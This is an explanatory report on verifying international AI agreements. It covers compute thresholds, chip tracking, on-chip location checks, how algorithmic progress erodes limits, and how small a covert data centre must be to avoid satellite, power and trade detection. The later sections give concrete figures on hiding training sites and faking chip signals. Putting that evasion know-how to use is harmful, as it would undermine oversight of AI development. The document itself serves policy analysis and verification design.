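# How technical advances in AI and hardware affect the verification of international AI agreements

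## What has to be checked in an international AI agreement, and how is it done?

An international AI agreement is a deal between states to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence. It might cap the size of the models they train, or rule out certain military uses. Verification is how each party finds out whether the others comply. Most verification proposals focus on compute, the computing power that trains or runs an AI system, because advanced AI needs a great deal of it and the specialised chips that supply it are hard to make and fairly hard to hide. These conditions are not permanent, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and chipmakers keep fitting more compute into a building of a given size. Engineers are also working on hardware that would let inspectors check things nobody can check today. The things a verifier can check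 therefore change every few years, and a lasting agreement has to allow for that.

### Why rivals need to check each other

An AI agreement between the United States and China, the two states that matter most for AI, would need verification because they do not trust each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford, compares the position of such states to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from cooperating but each gains more by cheating, whatever the other does. A state that stops training larger models while its rival continues in secret falls behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, finds the same fear in domestic politics, where lobbyists in Washington appear to have dissuaded Congress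 from adopting strict safety rules by arguing that such rules would give America's lead to China.

Verification changes a state's incentives if cheating is likely to be detected in time. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue that the verifier must be very likely to catch a violation, and must do so before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Arms control offers a precedent. Harack and colleagues recount that, towards the end of the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles made more deals realistic and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

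Even good inspectors cannot create a shared interest where none exists. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy magazine, considers a US-Chinese agreement to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Both states might want one if they expect AI development to continue, if neither thinks a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and if the harm from an emergency counter-mobilisation would outweigh the gains from concealment. A government that believes a large lead would be decisive has much less reason to sign. The access that proves compliance may also expose commercial or military secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they examine.

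### Why the chips became the thing to check

AI development draws on data, algorithms and compute. Data sets and algorithms are information that a person can copy or carry across a border without leaving much trace, while chips are physical objects. Harack and colleagues argue that this makes compute easier to control than the other two inputs. They expect this to remain true as AI methods change, because every AI system has to run on some hardware. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists the necessity of compute first among its technical arguments.

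Practical facts about the industry also make verification easier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that verification is feasible because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a leading developer needs thousands of them. Few firms can make these chips, so monitors at a small number of factories could count new ones as they leave. The chips also use a lot of electricity, which is difficult to hide at scale.

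The usual unit for the compute behind a model is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single sum or multiplication of the kind that chips perform in enormous numbers. The total for a training run is:

number of chips × operations per second of each chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

The H100, a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) in a number format common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, a thousand H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and sixteen would take about five years. A verifier who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have been running can therefore calculate, without reading any code, the most computation the site could have used for training. A rule that applies above a set total of FLOP is called a compute threshold.

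Baker and colleagues distinguish limiting the number of operations used to train a model from limiting the danger it poses. Even perfect proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations would not show that the number was the right one.

### A worked example: the MIRI proposal

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose authors fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could end in human extinction. Their draft agreement of November 2025 is a convenient example because it is strict and because it comes with numbers. A coalition led by the United States and China would apply these limits:

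| Activity | Rule in the MIRI proposal |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Only in monitored facilities |

H100-equivalents measure a mix of hardware by the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect a well-funded university laboratory but not a hobbyist.

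The ban would start below the scale of models that already existed when the authors wrote. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Existing models could stay in use, but research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify would be restricted separately. The authors think the scheme would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it immediately, but they warn that advances in AI methods could weaken it.

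### Four things an agreement can limit

Chips and the data centres that house them are the easiest things to see. A large data centre is a big building with a heavy power supply and cooling equipment, and its chips pass through factories and customs on the way there. Proving that no hidden site exists is still difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that covert data centres may escape detection and that developers may learn to make many scattered sites work as one, whereas the supply chain for chips is narrow. They would still monitor buildings, but they expect chip counts to be more reliable.

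Training runs are harder to observe, because chips training a new model sit in the same racks and draw on the same power supply as chips running an existing one (inference). Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish the two when the operator is trying to deceive. They describe a more laborious method called compute accounting. The parties locate the chips and rule out sites that could not support a large run. The operator of each remaining site keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the verifier tests it, for instance by re-running a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call building the trusted data centre "a tall order". Better algorithms also weaken the evidence from unexplained chip-hours, because they reduce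 the number needed for a violation.

Limits on how a model is used are also hard to verify, because anyone who obtains a copy of its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, can run it on suitable hardware. A verifier would have to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart see most promise in security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data centre, which inspectors could then watch closely. That does not help with a drone or a missile that carries its own AI, and Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for such devices to stay very hard to verify.

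Research leaves the least physical evidence of the activities to be checked, and some of it needs only a few people and a small number of chips. An agreement might still restrict research, because better algorithms let developers gain capability without crossing any compute threshold. MIRI sees the small number of people with the relevant skills, likely thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, as an advantage. Its draft agreement relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find out what they are doing.

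### Three groups of methods

Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods and sort them by whose cooperation each one needs.

National technical means is the arms-control term for monitoring that a state can do without the other side's permission. Wasil and colleagues include remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. For example, satellites can use infrared imaging to look for the heat from a large cluster. Chips turn practically all their electricity into heat, which the cooling system must release, so the cluster can show up as a warm spot even if its roof looks ordinary. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan its inspections. But a warm spot may be some other kind of plant, and images can't show what a chip was computing. Energy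 measurements are a little more informative because an analyst can use them to roughly estimate the number of operations performed, although Wasil and colleagues think coarse readings may catch only large violations. Any verifier also has to expect a determined state to disguise its sites or split them up.

Other methods require the suspected state to give inspectors access to its data centres, chip factories or AI developers. Scher and Thiergart describe data-centre inspections in which inspectors count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none are removed. This method relies only on chips being physical objects, so it could start immediately if governments agreed to it. Counting chips shows how much computing a site could do, but Wasil and colleagues expect that the chips would also have to keep some form of activity log to show what they were used for. Inspectors who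 visit developers can also conduct interviews, audit documents and perhaps review code, which gives them some chance of detecting forbidden research.

The remaining methods depend on the hardware itself. An on-chip mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware that reports or limits where or how the chip is used. Wasil and colleagues discuss two kinds, one that tracks location and one that reports unauthorised use. A chip's location can be checked by sending it messages from servers in known places and timing its signed replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, and several servers together narrow the area down. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can fake the chip's position. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the chips would probably need better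 protection against tampering before anyone relied on them.

Each method has weaknesses, so Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several that can compensate for one another. They also note that some of the hardware methods have no record of real-world use.

### How much of this would work?

Baker and colleagues examine whether combining verification methods would work against a state determined to hide what it is doing. They focus on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on devices (security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters) and three on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work). A complete layer could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup.

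The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, because so much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The devices could be more exact, but Baker and colleagues expect a capable state to get around them until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems. They found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but these solutions on paper are still some way from a device that has survived an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

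Scher and Thiergart consider verification of many AI agreements likely to be feasible even if states need it very soon, although the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed require years of research and development. Physical access can substitute for the missing technology. For example, if a government lets foreign inspectors live alongside its machines, there is less need for tamper-proof chips. They list several things that need an early start, including mutually trusted data centres, chips that can do only selected tasks such as inference, protection of model weights against theft, and secure processors that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work.

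Harack and colleagues deliberately make more pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover this work too, so inspectors could not simply look at everything. They also suppose that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training over distant sites at little cost. Under these assumptions, they judged that rules for data-centre computation could not be verified in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort. One way would be to install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and set up a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for confidential computations. They rated the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited in 2025 and still limited after the five years. They judged that a joint project in which states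 pool their resources could already be verified.

The reports differ more about how much intrusion a state will accept than about engineering. A state that accepts a lot of intrusion can have an agreement sooner.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey on the forum LessWrong by a self-described non-expert, reports that the tools are still not ready to deploy two years after the earliest of these studies. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. The missing tools would allow operators to switch them on again. It is fairly easy to verify that a data centre is idle, but harder to verify that a busy one does only permitted work. Because the MIRI proposal would keep existing models in service, it would have to begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access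 to the chips.

### Where politics stands in late 2026

No international agreement that limits AI development in this way is in force. Pressure for one has come partly from the industry. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the newsletter Amodo, reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

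*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes a plan in three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has committed to without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, where Amodei calls verifying compliance a serious challenge. Training would slow down but not stop under this plan, so verifiers would have to check data centres that are still in use, which is harder.

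Governments have done less. After a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for the technology to remain under human control (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026).

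Trump and Xi agreed on one principle, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent mentioned no way of checking this limit on how armed forces use AI, which is close to the area where Harack and colleagues see the poorest prospects for verification. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

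Researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere have begun to work on verification together. On 24 November, one such group, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), set out three approaches in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which could complement one another. They stress that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing, and talks with the relevant authorities and companies.

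## What happens to a limit on computing power when algorithms improve?

A compute threshold becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP because its drafters consider models trained above that level dangerous. A few years later, someone may be able to build an equally dangerous model with a run that the treaty permits, on a cluster small enough to hide. How soon that happens depends on how fast methods improve and whether small projects gain as much as large ones, and researchers disagree about both.

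### Where the savings come from

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. Researchers usually measure it by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that better software reduces this amount. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the reduction as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only C / f(C), the new method's gain is f(C). A gain of 4 means it needs a quarter of the compute. The gain is a function of C because a method may help large runs more than small ones.

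Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists algorithms, data quality and training techniques as sources of these savings. In 2017, developers began moving from LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to Transformers, which process the words of a passage in parallel. This is the best-known change in architecture, the way a neural network is put together. A later architecture, the mixture of experts, uses only some parts of the network for each piece of text, and Gundlach and colleagues put its gain at about twofold. Developers have also improved the rules for adjusting a model during training, and they choose training text more carefully. The estimated gain from better data is at most threefold, and Gundlach and colleagues call this estimate highly uncertain.

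Estimates of algorithmic progress leave out some engineering work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, points out that as chips get faster and clusters larger, engineers have to work hard just to keep the chips busy. An outsider sees a bigger model and chips running at the same share of their top speed as last year, and credits the whole improvement to compute. A verifier who calculates what a site could have trained also has to assume a share of top speed, and a small secret team without those engineers may well fall short of it.

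### How fast efficiency has risen

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the historical baseline. It fits an equation, in which each year of research makes compute more effective, to the results of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The median estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three, with an interval from about 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text.

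*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate, about sixfold a year, using a different method. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, quickly become too easy for new models, so no single test covers both old and new ones. The researchers used 1,324 test scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. On this scale, a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, and when the two are equal, the model gets half the test right. The scale makes it possible to compare how much compute it took to reach the same capability in different years. The method reduces capability to one number, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. They consider their result broadly consistent with earlier work, and sixfold falls just inside the 2024 interval.

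MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain much higher, at between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. It fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least compute for their level of capability, and it includes improvements made after pretraining. A commenter on LessWrong objected that some of the models being caught up with, such as Grok 3, were inefficient to begin with because their developers had used extra compute to make up for weaker methods, which made them easy to match with less compute. The commenter expects that without such models the method would give results similar to the older estimates.

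But a verifier can't dismiss the larger figure entirely. A state that secretly rebuilds a publicly known model is catching up, so it benefits from everything that has become known since the original was built, and it may be able to train on the original's output.

The pace of algorithmic progress may also be changing. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers attribute much of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate concerns capability, so it can't be converted directly into a rate of gains in algorithmic efficiency, but it is a reason to doubt that a rate measured up to 2023 still holds.

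### What this does to a fixed threshold

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a constant factor g every year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Here C0 is the compute that the capability needs today. If that is 10^26 FLOP, then at g = 3 the capability would need 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, after three years. At g = 6 it would need 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The table starts from the same 10^26 FLOP and adds a slower and a faster rate.

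| Yearly gain g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 9.5 × 10^19 |

The thousand H100s from the earlier calculation would take about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, which is too long for anyone to try. Three years later, better algorithms could let the same chips reach the same capability in three and a half months at g = 3, or in two weeks at g = 6.

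By the formula, a threshold set 100 times below the compute that a dangerous capability needs today loses that margin in 4.2 years at g = 3 and in 2.6 years at g = 6. The MIRI proposal's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP has roughly this margin if the dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP. At g = 6, the compute needed for that capability would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which the proposal leaves training unrestricted, after a little over five years.

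The last row ends with a single H100 doing the work in three days, which looks absurd. A rate measured over two or three years of catching up probably doesn't continue like that, and some evidence suggests why it might not.

### Do small runs share in the gains?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to check this by tracing the gains to specific changes. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the move away from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with a generous allowance for innovations they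 did not test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing gain appears only in large runs. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the largest runs of 2017, the advantage grows to about 77 times. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers, together with a later correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text, accounts for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so all their results for large runs are extrapolated. They also cite a critique by Whitfill (2025), who argues that the older figure may be about ten times too high because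 newer models also tend to be larger.

A gain of less than 100-fold over eleven years is at most about 1.5-fold a year, the rate in the top row of the table. If small runs improve at that speed, a low threshold loses its effect far more slowly than the usual estimates suggest. As the compute needed for a capability falls, the runs that could produce it also get smaller, and methods that help mainly at large scale improve them less. The fall in required compute would then slow, so using a single g from the largest runs in the formula would overstate the eventual reduction.

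Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that scale dependence distorts companies' own figures for algorithmic progress much. He has heard rumours of tenfold gains a year and guesses how a company would calculate such a figure. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, a gain of about three. Part of that gain depends on the run being larger. With the 10^25 FLOP the company used in 2025, the gain from its 2026 methods might be 2.5. The difference is small over a single year, but Davidson is considering constant compute. A secret project may have a hundred or a thousand times less compute than the leaders, and the difference could then be much larger.

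If a few big steps account for most of the gains, progress will also be less steady than the formula assumes. A single step worth a factor of 77 erodes a threshold about as much as four years of progress at g = 3. A verifier who had seen several years of slow progress would still have little basis for predicting the next year's.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much compute the leading models used. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives some information from inside Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

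Epoch AI takes nearly the opposite view on the first point. Its overview of trends, updated in November 2026, describes AI progress as "dominated by scale" and estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The two views are closer than they sound. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute accounts for 59 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale; if efficiency grows sixfold, compute accounts for 47 per cent. Which contributes more depends on the estimate and the period, and algorithms could easily contribute more at a company whose models kept improving while most of its training runs stayed below 10^26. The more algorithms contribute, the more capability can grow under a treaty's fixed compute threshold.

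A threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, many of which used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese outlet that covers AI. The article adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even with no restraints on its internal research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 to decide which models carry safety duties, and Anthropic has argued since June for 10^25. By the formula, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about two years of algorithmic progress at g = 3 and a year and three months at g = 6.

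The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and they may be the models that matter. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, calls the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. In the discussion under it, Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26. He guesses that one of them, Fable 5, took 3 × 10^26. If methods found since then cut the compute needed to a third, rebuilding it would still take 10^26. On those numbers, a threshold of 10^26 would equal the compute needed to rebuild the model, and a threshold of 10^25 would still be of some use. But the numbers are guesses, and Nesov has just had to revise earlier ones. He had put the compute behind an earlier series of Claude models at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s and now thinks 25,000 is more likely.

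Such errors are why the third point matters for monitoring. Analysts who overestimate the compute behind a known model also overestimate what a rival would need to copy it. They then look for secret sites larger than the rival would need and set thresholds too high. A verifier with only satellite images and published prices may be wrong by a factor of two or more and not find out for a year.

The rate of algorithmic progress is even harder to see from outside. *Over eight months of progress in two* recounts that when Anthropic's Mythos model made an unexpected jump in 2026, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research but kept the details secret. Inspectors would need access to the company's own records. METR had such access for about eleven weeks, including internal data and staff interviews, and reported its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration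 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw the evidence it found most informative, but Anthropic removed most of it from the report, saying it could help other developers. Admitting an inspector from a rival state would be much harder, because proving whether a company's methods have improved comes close to describing them.

### Two replies in defence of compute limits

Defenders of limits on compute can argue that the limits remain useful as algorithms improve, first because better algorithms help legal developers as well as secret projects. If a secret project has 10^24 FLOP and the largest legal run has 10^26, a new method that makes both ten times more efficient still leaves the legal run a hundred times ahead. As calculated earlier, this puts the secret project 4.2 years behind at g = 3 and 2.6 years behind at g = 6. If large runs gain more from new methods than small ones, the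 lead grows. Legal developers could use this lead to prepare defences against the capabilities the secret project will eventually have.

This argument works as long as the danger lies in being behind a rival, because a state that fears losing a military or economic lead can tolerate a cheater who is three years behind. It works badly if a capability is dangerous in itself, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon, because the secret project eventually reaches that capability even if others are further ahead. An agreement that bans large runs everywhere also reduces the lead, since nobody can legally train the stronger model. And if the largest legal runs keep getting more capable, as the argument requires, the threshold is not holding capability down.

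According to backslashN, a proposal called Plan A relies on this lead. Developers would publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. The monitored projects would have to move fast enough to stay ahead of the unmonitored ones. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to be dangerous. Another commenter draws the milder conclusion that secret projects are easier than expected under the plan, so a pause cannot last as long.

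The other reply is that finding better algorithms also takes compute, so a limit on compute slows the algorithmic progress that erodes it. For example, in 2020 a team that included Jared Kaplan published an incorrect rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments, and a 2022 paper corrected it. The error mattered little in small runs and more in larger ones, so researchers confined to small runs had less chance of noticing it. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that the steady growth of compute, around fourfold a year for notable models, may explain most of what others have measured as algorithmic progress. Kaplan emphasizes algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI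 research, and 机器之心 mentions experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, as things that use it.

Small experiments do, however, reveal some of what happens at scale, since Gundlach and colleagues could see the Transformer's growing advantage in runs that a university can afford. Davidson's example suggests that with constant compute a gain of 3 might shrink only to 2.5, although he made up those numbers to show the method. He worries more about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms that produce the next AI systems while the hardware stays the same. In many models, whether this can happen depends on a ratio he calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to research. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, while if it is below 1, each improvement takes so much more effort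 than the last that progress fades. An r above 1 would be the worst case for any compute limit, because the capability achievable with the permitted hardware would grow at an accelerating rate.

A threshold for single training runs hardly restricts research into algorithms, because a developer can run any number of experiments below it. The largest known data centre has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40 per cent of its top speed, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days, so in a year it could complete more than 150 separate runs just below a threshold of that size. To slow the search for better algorithms, compute limits have to restrict the total number of chips or the share of them that may be used for experiments. The MIRI proposal comes closer to this, because it also covers groups of chips and research itself.

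Researchers can still only infer how much a cap on total compute would slow the search for better algorithms. Davidson asks AI companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would show how much of the progress remains when compute stops growing. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures to make public, including how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own allocation.

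## Do cheaper and more efficient chips make a secret project easier to hide?

Cheaper and more efficient chips make a secret project easier to hide if it is aiming for a fixed capability, although most of the effect comes from better algorithms. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips the project needs, and better chips reduce the electricity, cooling and money needed for a given amount of computing. A project meant to overtake the world's leading developers is still hard to hide, because their sites are growing fast and it would need sites of comparable size.

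### What gives a site away

Cooling equipment is the main thing that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in a satellite image. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, works out how this sign and others fade as a site gets smaller. It assumes about 1 kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Others with a similar steady load |
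|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, bitcoin mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A very large number of mid-size businesses |

The largest of these sites stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Cooling towers pay for themselves only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a smaller data centre uses the same kind of chillers as a hotel. The smallest site in the table would fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

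Joshua Clymer's image classifier shows the same pattern. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The hit rate also does not count false alarms, which matter a great deal in a search of a whole country.

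Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts with news, satellite images and earlier research, then uses building permits and company disclosures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this search has located sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It concentrates on the largest sites, so a more thorough search would find more. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as warning that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. Even when a site is known, its power capacity is a rough estimate. Epoch AI calculates it from the number and size of the cooling fans, and TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that the result can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn.

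Infrared images can show whether a site is running. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show activity in the cooling systems and substations. The heat alone would not reveal that the site, one of the largest in the United States, belongs to a bitcoin mining company.

Electricity records help a verifier find data centres because a data centre draws almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load could also be a bitcoin mine, and American officials have identified 137 of those in the United States. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation or, as Wasil and colleagues note, grid data obtained through espionage. If a site generates its own power, its consumption does not appear in the grid data.

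Wasil and colleagues suggest checking trade records for chip imports that far exceed what a country's declared sites need. This works only if the verifier knows roughly how many chips the country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling contributes to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, and indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. Smuggled chips may well be in ordinary commercial data centres that satellites can see, but customs officers did not stop them at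 the border.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites, aircraft and power monitoring to fail to detect a site with only 100 H100-equivalents, but they rate staff, permits and sales records as partly effective even at that size. However, a small site employs fewer people who could reveal it.

All these ratings assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide. Vibration or noise sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it, so they are little use for searching. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. They count satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification because they consider the images less robust.

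### From a training run to a building

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the number of chips that a run needs:

chips = total FLOP / (top speed of one chip in FLOP/s × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training)

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s performs 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP that has to finish in that time therefore needs about 29,000 chips. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so the site would draw about 41 megawatts. With the rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip, it would draw 29 megawatts. Both totals are well above the 10 megawatts at which satellite images become reliable. The chips would cost about $900 million at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each.

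A project can use a smaller site if it runs for longer. Over 400 days, it needs about 10 megawatts and a quarter of the chips it would need over 100 days, but its staff have to keep the secret for four times as long.

Three years of algorithmic progress have a much larger effect. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, the site shrinks by a factor of 27, to about 1,100 chips and 1.5 megawatts. If it falls sixfold a year, the site shrinks by a factor of 216, to about 135 chips and 0.2 megawatts.

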